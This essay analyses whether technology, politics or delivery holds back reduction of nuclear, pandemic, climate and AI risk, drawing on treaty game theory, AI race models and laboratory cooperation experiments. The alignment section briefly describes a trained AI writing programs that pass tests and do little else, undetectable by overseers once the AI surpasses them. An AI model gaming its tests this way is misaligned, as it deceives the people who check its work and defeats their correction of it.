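# Technical and Political Bottlenecks in Reducing Nuclear, Pandemic, Climate and AI Risk

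## What it means for a risk to be held back by technology, politics or delivery

Researchers usually count nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among the global catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could kill or ruin people on every continent at once. Governments, scientists and campaigners have worked on some of them for decades, on nuclear war since 1945, but all four remain. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, and nobody knows a method that would remove the danger. Sometimes it is political, and the governments or firms that would have to adopt a known method decline, often because each would bear the burden while everyone shared the benefit. Sometimes it is delivery, and an agreed measure is carried out late or in only some of the places that need it.

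Anyone with limited money or time to spend on these risks needs to know whether technology, politics or delivery is holding back progress. More research will not persuade a government that refuses to use a workable method it already has, and a treaty achieves little if its signatories do not know how to reduce the risk.

### Three kinds of bottleneck, and a test for each

A *bottleneck* is the factor whose improvement would reduce a risk most, given the present state of the other factors. The bottleneck can therefore change as those factors improve. Once a good vaccine exists, persuading people to take it may reduce the risk more than improving the vaccine further.

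A bottleneck is *technical* when no known method would work, even if everyone agreed to use it and pay for it. The test is whether the risk would fall if every government agreed tomorrow to reduce it. The risk of nuclear war would fall, because the states that own warheads know how to take them apart. For AI, the answer depends on what the governments agree to. An agreement never to build systems more capable than the people overseeing them would immediately reduce the danger from such systems. If governments instead agreed to build such systems safely, they would need a method for doing so, and experts dispute whether AI is the only one of the four risks that lacks a method.

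A bottleneck is *political* when a workable method exists but those who must adopt it lack the will or the incentive. The test is whether they would use the tool if it were free. Americans could get COVID-19 vaccines without paying, yet many did not. *Deus ex Technologica*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that when Francis Collins retired as head of the US National Institutes of Health, he said he had never imagined 60 million Americans would still be unvaccinated. If people would use a free tool, the obstacle is its price, which a subsidy or cheaper engineering could remove, so these cases are partly political and partly technical.

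Many political bottlenecks are *collective-action problems*, in which everyone would gain if everyone acted, but each party gains more by leaving the cost to others. These problems are harder to solve when the damage crosses borders. Asbestos and leaded petrol cause local damage, so a single country or city can repair it, even if doing so is expensive. Climate change is global, and Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* argues that in such cases failures of international cooperation can block technical fixes that already exist.

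An *implementation gap* exists when governments or firms know a method and have agreed on it, but carry it out late, partially or badly. The test is whether the agreed measure would work if carried out as written. A vaccination campaign that would end an outbreak if health workers reached every village on their list has a delivery problem. When a climate pledge would leave emissions far too high even if every signatory honoured it, the problem is what the negotiators agreed to.

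*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on how societies regulate new technologies, uses finer categories. It describes the capability to control a risk as a mixture of technical competency, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support, and the mixture varies with the risk. The article also discusses a dilemma that the historian of science David Collingridge described. Regulators can still steer a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it and it is harder to change. A technical bottleneck can therefore become a political one simply because time passes.

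### What reducing each risk would take

Reducing the risk of nuclear war would require states with warheads to own fewer of them, other states not to acquire them, and all states to lower the chance that an accident, a false alarm or a crisis leads to a launch. When China tested its first bomb in October 1964, the Federation of American Scientists (1964) argued that only enforced international agreements could prevent the spread of nuclear arms.

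For pandemics, health authorities would have to detect new outbreaks early, slow their spread, and get vaccines and treatments made and distributed within months, in poor countries as well as rich ones. Laboratories and governments would also have to reduce the chance that a dangerous pathogen escapes or somebody releases one on purpose.

For climate change, the world would have to cut net greenhouse gas emissions to about zero. That means replacing fossil fuel power plants with renewable power, and petrol vehicles with electric ones, on a very large scale.

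For advanced AI, developers would have to make their systems reliably do what people intend and keep them away from anyone who would use them to do harm. Competing companies and states would also have to avoid skipping these precautions, which is easier if they can check on each other.

### Alignment and verification

*Alignment* is making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The problem arises because developers train a modern system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They set up a very large network of adjustable numbers, and a training process changes the numbers until the system's outputs score well. The score may differ from what the developers had in mind. If it is the number of tests a computer program passes, training may produce a system that writes good programs, or one that writes programs that pass the tests and do little else. An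 expert can tell the difference by reading the program. With *superhuman AI*, meaning AI that outperforms the people who must check its work, the expert may not be able to, in which case the ordinary way of correcting mistakes fails.

*Verification* is checking that a party keeps an agreement without trusting its word. After China's 1964 nuclear test, the US Atomic Energy Commission analysed the radioactive debris and concluded, without asking China, that the bomb had used uranium-235 and an implosion trigger, a more difficult design than observers had expected. An underground test leaves outsiders far less to collect, and the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and outer space but left underground tests legal. An agreement between two states to limit the training of AI systems would be closer to the underground case, because training takes place inside data centres, on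 the same kinds of chip that serve ordinary customers. A rival can photograph the building and estimate its power supply without learning what the chips compute.

Progress on AI alignment does not bring progress on verification. A company could align its system perfectly and still be unable to prove to a competitor that it had respected a limit. Verification could also succeed without alignment, since two states could check compliance with every clause of a treaty on systems that neither knew how to align.

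### The older argument about technical fixes

The question of when engineering can stand in for politics is much older than modern AI. The best-known advocate of using engineering this way was Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. He later wrote that he had come to see nuclear energy as the ultimate "technological fix" (Johnston, 2018, *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that a social problem exists because many people behave in ways that harm society, so solving it means persuading many people to behave differently. He argued that a technological problem involves far fewer decisions. For example, once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy, setting up the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. Weinberg therefore asked whether engineers could reduce social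 problems to technological ones without changing people's attitudes.

In his examples, an intra-uterine device requires one decision, whereas the contraceptive pill requires motivation every day. Safer cars protect drunk drivers even when campaigns fail to change their behaviour. Nuclear-powered desalination, at the cost he expected, would end water shortages near the coast without people having to use less water. His boldest claim was that the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing to a quick fix for war, because it had made a large war so clearly suicidal that leaders would avoid one whatever their morals.

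Weinberg conceded that technological fixes were incomplete and "metastable", and likely to replace one social problem with another. He thought the peace kept by the hydrogen bomb was unstable because an attacker still had so large an advantage, and his remedy, civil defence, was also technical. He wrote that technology would never replace social engineering, though it could buy time for it.

Jerome Wiesner, formerly President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York, formerly chief scientist at the Pentagon, had at least as much experience of weapons and had already rejected that remedy. In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964), they argued that fallout shelters would not protect people from blast or fire, that a shelter programme would lead to demands for stronger shelters, and that the other side's planners would have to read the programme as preparation for a first strike.

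Wiesner and York based their general case against defence on arithmetic. In the Battle of Britain, shooting down a tenth of the attacking aircraft was enough to win, because a bomber that survived only ten missions on average could not do decisive damage. A nuclear attacker can aim ten missiles at each important target and needs only one to arrive, so a defence that stops 90 percent of them still fails. The defender also starts late, because it cannot design a defence until it knows something about the weapon. Nike-Zeus, an American system designed to shoot down incoming warheads one by one, faced decoys and rockets that carried several warheads, and the Pentagon abandoned it before deployment. Meanwhile, the number of Americans a Soviet attack might kill or injure had risen from millions in the early 1950s to roughly 100 million. Both powers were growing stronger but less secure, and Wiesner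 and York judged that this dilemma "has no technical solution".

The ecologist Garrett Hardin took that phrase as his starting point. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) defines a technical solution as one that changes only the techniques of natural science and requires little or no change in human values. Hardin's subject was population growth, which he illustrated with a shared pasture. Each herdsman who adds an animal keeps nearly all the profit and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so all of them add animals until the pasture fails. As a remedy, he favoured coercion agreed to by the people affected.

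Just after the passage Hardin quotes, Wiesner and York said they were optimistic about finding a solution. They called the partial test ban of 1963 an important first step towards it. Next they wanted a ban on all nuclear tests, including those underground, because its policing and inspection procedures would build the confidence needed for disarmament. In present terms they had described a political bottleneck, though one where agreement would need technical help. Governments already knew this. According to the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington, the United States and Britain agreed with the Soviet Union in 1958 to sponsor a conference of scientific experts before deciding anything about a moratorium on testing. But answering the technical questions did not settle the matter. An American panel that included York warned in 1961, in a report attached to Fisk's letter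 to McCloy of March 21, that positions on a test ban should not be "controlled by the technical issues". Governments completed a comprehensive treaty in 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. The Obama administration said in 2009 that it would ask the Senate to reconsider, and it commissioned a new technical review, which Corden describes and which appeared in 2012. The Senate did not vote again during Obama's presidency.

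Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University looked for a more discriminating answer in an article in *Nature* in 2008. They compared vaccination, which has made steady progress for two centuries, with the teaching of reading, where a century of research has not produced compelling evidence of better results. From the contrast they drew three rules, which Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, reproduces:

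- The technology must largely embody the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution. Most of what prevents the disease is in the vial, whereas success in teaching a child to read depends on much besides the method.
- People must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Doctors, parents, schools, insurers and regulators can then act together without first settling an argument.
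- Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

They wrote that improving outcomes is far harder when knowledge has to be put into practice through training, incentives, organisations or public policy, and that governments should present research on such problems as exploration with a significant chance of failure. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* quotes them as saying that vaccines succeed even within "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". Technologies like vaccines need less skill to deliver and less persuasion to spread.

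The rules indicate only the odds of progress, and they can mislead. Hill notes that Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change and preferred research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air to research on low-carbon energy. That choice looks doubtful because the price of solar power has since fallen sharply. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, argue that meeting the rules does not guarantee progress, and that progress is possible without meeting them, since Volta made the electric battery with no body of theory or standard core to build on. They prefer to use the rules to screen out poor prospects. In their formal version, experts score a technology between 0 and 1 on each rule, and a "veto axiom" sets the overall score to zero if any score is zero.

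### Multiplying the three factors

Simple multiplication has the same property and shows how a bottleneck works. Suppose a method works in 90 percent of cases when used properly, 20 percent of the people who should adopt it do so, and 70 percent of those adopters carry it out well. The share of the risk removed is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.126, or about an eighth. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how possible improvements compare.

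| Change | Method works | Adopted | Delivered well | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.126 |
| Perfect the method | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Perfect the delivery | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| Double adoption | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.252 |

Adoption is by far the main bottleneck here. Raising it from 20 to a little over 22 percent does as much good as perfecting the method. In general, raising a factor from *f* to 1 multiplies the share of risk removed by 1/*f*, which is 1.11 for the method, 1.43 for delivery and 5 for adoption. If the method instead worked only 5 percent of the time and adoption were 90 percent, the method would be the bottleneck. The share removed would then be 0.0315, and universal adoption would raise it only to 0.035, while doubling the method's success rate would raise it to 0.063.

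Such a calculation has two limits as a guide to funding. First, it leaves out the time and money each improvement would take. If two extra points of adoption take ten years of diplomacy and perfecting the method takes one year in a laboratory, a funder may reasonably choose the laboratory. Second, it assumes that half the adoption brings half the benefit. That is roughly true of carbon dioxide, where each tonne avoided counts about the same. It is not true where one hold-out can undo everyone else's work, as when a disease survives in a single country and spreads again from there. Doubling adoption from 20 to 40 percent might then achieve almost nothing. Economists who model treaties treat such cases separately.

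The calculation also treats the three factors as independent, but often they are not, because a better method can raise adoption. Sarewitz thought that technologies meeting all three rules were better able to overcome political and organisational obstacles. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* reports a similar argument about climate, that if clean technology becomes cheaper than dirty fuel, every country will want it and there will be no burden left to share. Suppose that research improves the method in the example from 0.9 to 0.95 and also makes it cheap enough to raise adoption from 0.2 to 0.5. The share of risk removed rises to about 0.33, compared with 0.133 if adoption had not changed. Nearly all the benefit of this technical work therefore comes through politics, in the form of higher adoption. Verification can have the same effect, since a government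 that refused an agreement it could not check may sign one that it can.

A technical advance can also reduce adoption. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2021) warned that solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, poses a moral hazard because the prospect of a quick fix weakens the will to pay for carbon taxes and renewable energy. If a perfect method led enough people to relax that adoption fell from 0.2 to 0.15, the share of risk removed would drop from 0.126 to 0.105. An adversary can also respond to progress by developing a countermeasure. Wiesner and York observed that work on missile defence had turned out to be the best way to promote the invention of decoys to defeat it.

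## Game theory of cooperation and cheaper safe technology

Whether a better method raises or lowers adoption depends partly on what each government or firm expects the others to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. The models in this section don't measure the size of real-world effects, but they do indicate which features of a technology make cooperation easier.

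### How individual efforts combine

A public good benefits everyone, and nobody can exclude others from it. A stable climate is one example, and the end of polio would be another. The temptation to leave the work to others depends on how individual efforts combine to produce the good.

Limiting climate change depends on *total effort*, and the temptation to free ride is strong because a country that cuts its emissions receives only a small share of the benefit. Eradicating a disease depends on the *weakest link*, the country where it survives longest. A country gains nothing by leaving its share of the work to its neighbours, because they cannot do it. The usual obstacle is a country too poor or too disordered to eliminate the disease, and richer countries then have a selfish reason to pay for the work.

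Inventing a vaccine depends on the *single best effort*. Because one success is enough, a country that expects to gain more than the research costs may pay for it alone, though it would prefer that someone else did. Arms control requires *mutual restraint*. Restraint costs a state little money and may even save some, but each state fears that a rival will build the weapons it has given up.

The economist Scott Barrett organises his book *Why Cooperate?* around these distinctions. He gives a separate chapter to coordination, in which states only need to agree on a common standard. His examples in the Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) include deflecting asteroids and keeping international time. The predictions about free riding have some experimental support. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer expected the least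 free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games, and their experiments strongly confirmed this.

A single risk can involve more than one of these. Finding a way to align AI would be a single best effort, if whoever found it shared it. Refraining from building a system that nobody can yet align requires mutual restraint, and one reckless developer could undo everyone else's. A philanthropist acting alone can fund the research but cannot buy the restraint in the same way.

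### A treaty that no member wants to leave

Suppose ten identical countries face a total-effort problem in which each can adopt a clean technology. Each adoption gives every country, including the adopter, a benefit of 1 and costs the adopter *c*. If *c* is below 1, every country adopts out of self-interest. If *c* is between 1 and 10, no country adopts alone, even though each adoption is worth 10 to the world.

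Now suppose *k* countries sign a treaty and act in their joint interest. Each member's adoption gives the members a combined benefit of *k*, so they all adopt if *k* is at least *c*. Each member then receives *k* − *c*, and each outsider receives *k* without adopting.

A member stays in the treaty only if the others would stop adopting without it. If the remaining *k* − 1 members would still adopt, a member that leaves loses 1 and saves *c*, which is more than 1. If *k* − 1 is smaller than *c*, the others stop adopting and the leaver gets nothing. The treaty is therefore a *self-enforcing agreement*, one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, only when it has just enough members to make adoption worthwhile, which is the smallest whole number at or above *c*. Outsiders do not join because joining would bring them 1 and cost them *c*.

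When adoption costs each country 3.5, the stable treaty has four members. The four adoptions give the ten countries a combined benefit of 10 × 4 = 40 and cost the members 4 × 3.5 = 14, for a net gain of 26. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

| Cost of adopting | Adopters | Total gain | Total gain if all ten adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
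| 0.9 | 10, without a treaty | 91 | 91 |

Cutting the cost from 3.5 to 1.5 halves the number of adopters and lowers the total gain by a third. A smaller group can recover the cost of a cheaper technology, so each member can be more confident that the others would continue if it left. A smaller cut, from 3.5 to 3.1, keeps four members and raises the total gain to 27.6. But the large improvement comes only when the cost falls below 1 and a treaty is no longer needed.

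That threshold is strict because each country counts only its own share of the benefit, which is a tenth in the example. With a hundred equal countries, the share would be a hundredth, and the clean technology would have to cost almost as little as the dirty one before governments adopted it unprompted. The usual examples of clean technology becoming cheaper are solar power and the substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals.

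### What can hold a larger treaty together

The first row of the table illustrates an old and discouraging result. *Can a Focus on Breakthrough Technologies Improve the Performance of International Environmental Agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009) summarises the literature as finding that stable treaties are large when cooperation offers little benefit and typically very small otherwise.

Other economists have questioned its assumption that the remaining members stay together when one leaves. If any departure instead dissolved the whole treaty, all ten members of a ten-country treaty would stay, because with a cost of 3.5 each member receives 6.5 and a leaver would get nothing. But countries may not believe this threat, since after one departure the other nine could still earn 5.5 each by continuing and would lose that by stopping. Hoel and de Zeeuw also mention a less drastic version,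 in which countries foresee that others will follow the leaver out, but only until the treaty is stable again. De Zeeuw found that this may fail when it takes time to detect a departure.

Members could also punish outsiders, most obviously through trade measures. In the ten-country example, a penalty of more than 2.5 on each outsider would make joining worthwhile at a cost of 3.5. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes how the World Trade Organization ruled against the American steel tariffs of 2002 and allowed the European Union to retaliate. The EU targeted products such as Florida citrus fruit, and President Bush lifted the tariffs shortly before the retaliation was due to begin.

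The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which capped the emissions of industrialised countries, had no comparable penalty. The United States stayed out. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were 30 percent above its target. Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to secure participation, compliance and deep cuts together, and that progress on one tends to undermine another. When the United States withdrew, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for their forests before they would ratify, and the treaty's requirements were loosened to keep them in. He doubts that severe trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate in a climate treaty, and recommends separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each with suitable enforcement.

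### Technologies that become cheaper as others adopt them

In *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006), Barrett asked whether a different kind of technology could produce a large treaty if cheapness alone does not. Hoel and de Zeeuw report that he found it generally could not, except for technologies with increasing returns, where each adoption makes the next one more attractive.

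The ten-country example can show the exception. Suppose the first adopter pays 4, and the cost falls by 0.4 for every other country that has adopted. (Barrett's formula has the same form but also includes ordinary emission cuts, which I leave out.) A country that sees seven others adopt would pay 1.2 to gain 1, so it declines. With eight others it would pay 0.8, so it adopts. The tipping point is therefore eight countries. If fewer adopt, the technology fails, but once eight have adopted, the rest join out of self-interest. When all ten have adopted, each pays only 0.4 and the total net gain is 96.

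So a technology that costs its first adopter 4 does far better than one that costs everybody 3.5, which yielded 26. Narita and Wagner (2011), in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies*, attribute to Barrett the argument that a treaty built around a technology with strong network effects may be the better choice even if other ways of cutting emissions are cheaper. Their examples include pipelines that carry captured carbon dioxide to shared storage sites, and hydrogen vehicles, which need filling stations.

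The treaty also has a different task, because the problem is now a *coordination game*, in which each party wants to act if enough others do and none is tempted to leave once everyone has joined. However, universal adoption and no adoption are both Nash equilibria, and costs alone do not determine which will occur.

*Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Narita and Wagner, 2017) shows why this becomes harder once adoption takes time. Suppose that two of the ten countries can adopt now, irreversibly, and the other eight only later. Each of the two would pay 3.6 in the first period for a gain of 2, and so lose 1.6. In the next period, each earns 9.6 if the other eight follow and loses another 1.6 if they do not. The network effect that makes full adoption stable therefore also makes the early adopters' returns depend on what the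 other countries do later, which they have to guess.

Narita and Wagner conclude that expectations alone can decide the outcome when countries are patient, switching is cheap and the benefits of scale are large. They see long-term temperature targets as a way to coordinate expectations, which gives seemingly empty promises about 2050 a practical use. Their conclusion also suggests that a funder choosing among clean technologies should ask how many countries must adopt each one before adoption becomes worthwhile for the next country.

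Hoel and de Zeeuw object to a different part of Barrett's analysis, his assumption that the cost of adopting a technology is fixed once it has been developed. In their model, the adoption cost falls as countries spend more on research, and countries decide whether to join a treaty before any research begins. Their numerical example has 20 countries and an adoption cost equal to 225 divided by total research spending. With full cooperation, the countries would spend 67 on research, and each would have a net gain of 13.29. Without a treaty, they might still spend 225 in total, which would lower the adoption cost to 1 and give each country a net gain of 7.75.

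The prospect of this no-treaty outcome holds the large treaty together. Sixteen members spend 60 on research and receive 8.5 each. If one left, the other fifteen could get at most about 7.25 each by continuing, so they would abandon the treaty and rely on separate research, which gives everyone 7.75. The country that left would therefore be worse off. The four outsiders never adopt the technology, but they receive 16 each, almost twice as much as the members.

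A weak point in Hoel and de Zeeuw's argument is that their optimism depends on expectations almost as much as Narita and Wagner's worry does. Without a treaty, Hoel and de Zeeuw's model has a second equilibrium, in which no country pays for research because none expects the others to. If countries feared that outcome, the largest stable treaty in the example would have ten members and an average gain of 5.26.

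An expensive fallback technology may also help countries cooperate. *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* examines capturing carbon dioxide from the air at a high but constant cost per tonne. If countries prefer a cost-effective, self-enforcing treaty, access to this technology significantly increases their cooperation on ordinary emission cuts.

### The safety tax and the race to build AI

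A *safety tax* is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of choosing the safe version of a technology. For AI, it could mean months of additional testing, or using computing power to check a system instead of training a stronger one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a simple model of the fear that rivals will neglect safety to stay ahead. Each of two rival economies seeks security, defined as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Alignment work slows the growth of capability, so both cut it to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from the definition of security, which leaves out any disaster that would strike both.

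*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the probability that its system causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. If there is a disaster, every team receives nothing.

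When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader must choose a safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by a margin *d* and chooses safety level *s*, and the enmity between the teams is *e*. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of just under *s* − *d*. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. It will overtake whenever *s* is larger than *d*/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e* without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity reduces it to 60 percent.

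More competitors increase the danger because they narrow the gap between the best two teams. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, that gap averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* also reports, as a surprising finding, that the teams' knowledge of one another increases the danger.

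The same reasoning shows that a lower safety tax would make the leader safer. Suppose each unit of safety lowers a team's score by *t* units, where Armstrong and colleagues in effect set *t* to 1. The leader's safety level becomes *d*/(*te*), so halving the tax doubles the leader's safety for the same loss of speed. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the danger disappears once the tax has fallen to a fifth of its original level, and further cuts then increase the leader's speed. Partly reducing the tax helps much more here than it did in the treaty, but only because each team's capability is fixed and money cannot buy more of it.

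### When developers can buy more speed

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers that need computing power for both safety and performance. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely. Smaller subsidies typically improve overall safety if the recipient is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often reduce it if the recipient is only somewhat more so. The reduction probably occurs because the recipient spends part of the money on speed and its rivals cut their own precautions to keep up. Among similar developers, raising the price of computing power helps only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does.

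*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can change their speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading system is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its probability increases with the system's distance above the threshold.

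For example, suppose that profits grow by 20 percent a year when both firms race, that the threshold rises at half their top speed, and that the risk above it is constant. Keeping pace with the threshold carries no risk and gives 10 percent growth, so both firms are better off pacing if the annual risk of disaster from racing exceeds 10 percent. They may still race, because the risk depends on whichever firm is ahead, so a firm that slows down alone loses profit without making disaster less likely.

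Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both racing and pacing are equilibria when it is intermediate, and only pacing is an equilibrium when it is high. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but it does not eliminate the racing equilibrium, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance. Two firms that pace successfully use all of the extra safety progress to go faster, since they were already taking no risk. So more alignment research can turn a race into a coordination game, in which the firms face the same problem as the countries waiting for one another to build hydrogen filling stations.

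The two race models also differ on secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when rivals learn of a firm's internal progress only after a delay, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. In the older model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so it can use information to work out how many precautions it must drop but not to retaliate. Real laboratories adjust repeatedly, which favours transparency, at least if they can act on what they learn.

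*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long three laboratories would take to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. They would take 18 months if they raced and 69 under a common rule on research effort. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. If the laboratories were driven only by ordinary impatience and each counted only its own share of the danger, they would forgo a reduction of at most 0.0075 a month. Gan attributes the rest of the gap to the contest for commercial leadership.

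In the same calibration, racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Making every laboratory devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5 percent, lowers that to 53.6 percent, while a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 percent. Much of the difference comes from the assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of what it receives. Five times the computing power therefore speeds up learning by only about 62 percent. If safety research responded more strongly to money, the gap between the two policies would be smaller. Gan calls the numbers illustrative and takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. With a starting risk of 25 percent, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with over 90 percent in the main case.

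### What the models assume away

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two states to a moratorium instead of a race, depending on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty of the technology. In a simple example, winning is worth 10 to a state, but racing carries a 20 percent chance of a disaster that would mean a loss of 100. The expected loss of 20 exceeds the value of winning, so the state would do better to hold back even if its rival had already stopped. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as Prisoner's Dilemmas, where each side does best by defecting whatever the other does, and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other will.

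The game the players face therefore depends on how dangerous they believe the systems are, but most of these models assume that all players hold the same beliefs. Two laboratory directors with identical payoffs would choose differently if one put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and the other at 50 percent. Cheaper safety methods would not settle that disagreement, but evidence about the danger might.

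The models also simplify the players. The treaty calculation uses identical countries with no elections, lobbies or side payments, and it assumes that every government that signs complies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has two symmetric players and takes the effect of safety research as given, so it cannot show whether more research would slow the race. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about lost profits. If they also counted some of the harm to others, pacing would be easier to sustain.

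*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models AI agreements between countries, leaves out repeated renewal and renegotiation. Renewal could make agreement easier, because a state that expects to bargain again has more to lose by cheating. The model also assumes that findings are public and truthful, so it misses how false findings and private monitoring could make agreement harder.

Finally, the players calculate perfectly and care only about their own payoffs, but human players may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind chose unsafe development more often, so the state of the race matters as well as the size of the risk.

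## Laboratory games in which a group faces a shared loss

Economists and psychologists test ideas about cooperation by having people play games for real money. In the games below, group members must together contribute a certain sum or everyone loses. Experimenters can change one feature at a time, such as the size of the danger or how much the players know about it, and see whether more groups succeed.

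### The first collective-risk game

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) reports a game played by students in groups of six. Each player started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left, and the money in the account paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version they played.

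Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target when the risk of loss was 90 percent, one when it was 50 percent and none when it was 10 percent.

Missing the target was a failure of cooperation only in the 90 percent version, where every player would have preferred that the group reach it. A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps an average of €4 at a 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. Groups therefore had no good reason to reach the target at the lowest risk, and reaching it made no difference on average at 50 percent. Half of the groups at 90 percent failed even though they knew the odds. The players also had no chance to discuss what each would pay.

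### A danger line that is known exactly

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett, whose treaty models the previous section describes, and Astrid Dannenberg let players communicate. They put 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could buy and contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before playing, everyone proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

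With the threshold fixed at 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten did. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel settled it afterwards, no group avoided the loss in 20 games, half of which also had a loss of uncertain size. The average group contribution fell from about 151 chips to 77, although players proposed higher targets than when the threshold was fixed.

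The players' incentives explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is exactly 150 and the other nine players have given 15 chips each. The tenth player's 15 chips cost €6 and pay back €0.75, a net cost of €5.25, while withholding them brings the €15 loss. No player gains by cheating if the others pay, so this is a coordination game. It is also stable for everyone to give nothing, because one player's 20 chips cannot reach 150. Talking can determine which of the two outcomes occurs, since players who expect the others to keep their pledges do best by keeping their own. In the certainty games, 98 percent of players gave at least what they had pledged. The two groups that failed each did so because a single player gave far less than promised.

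Suppose instead that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200, and each of the ten players gives 20 chips. Each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Including the €0.05 that every chip pays each player, an expensive chip returns €0.20 to the player who spent €1 on it and €2 to the group as a whole. Every player therefore does better by withholding the expensive chips. If they all do, the group has 100 chips, disaster is certain, and even a cheap chip returns less to its contributor than it costs. The game is again a collective-action problem, and players use pledges to get others to contribute.

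### How exact the knowledge has to be

By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip pays for itself only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. If the range is *R* chips wide, each expensive chip lowers a player's expected loss by €15/*R* and pays back another €0.05, against a price of €1. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this dividing line with five ranges, all centred on 150.

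| Threshold | Return on one more €1 chip | Groups certain to be safe, out of 10 | Players who gave at least their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 | 18% |

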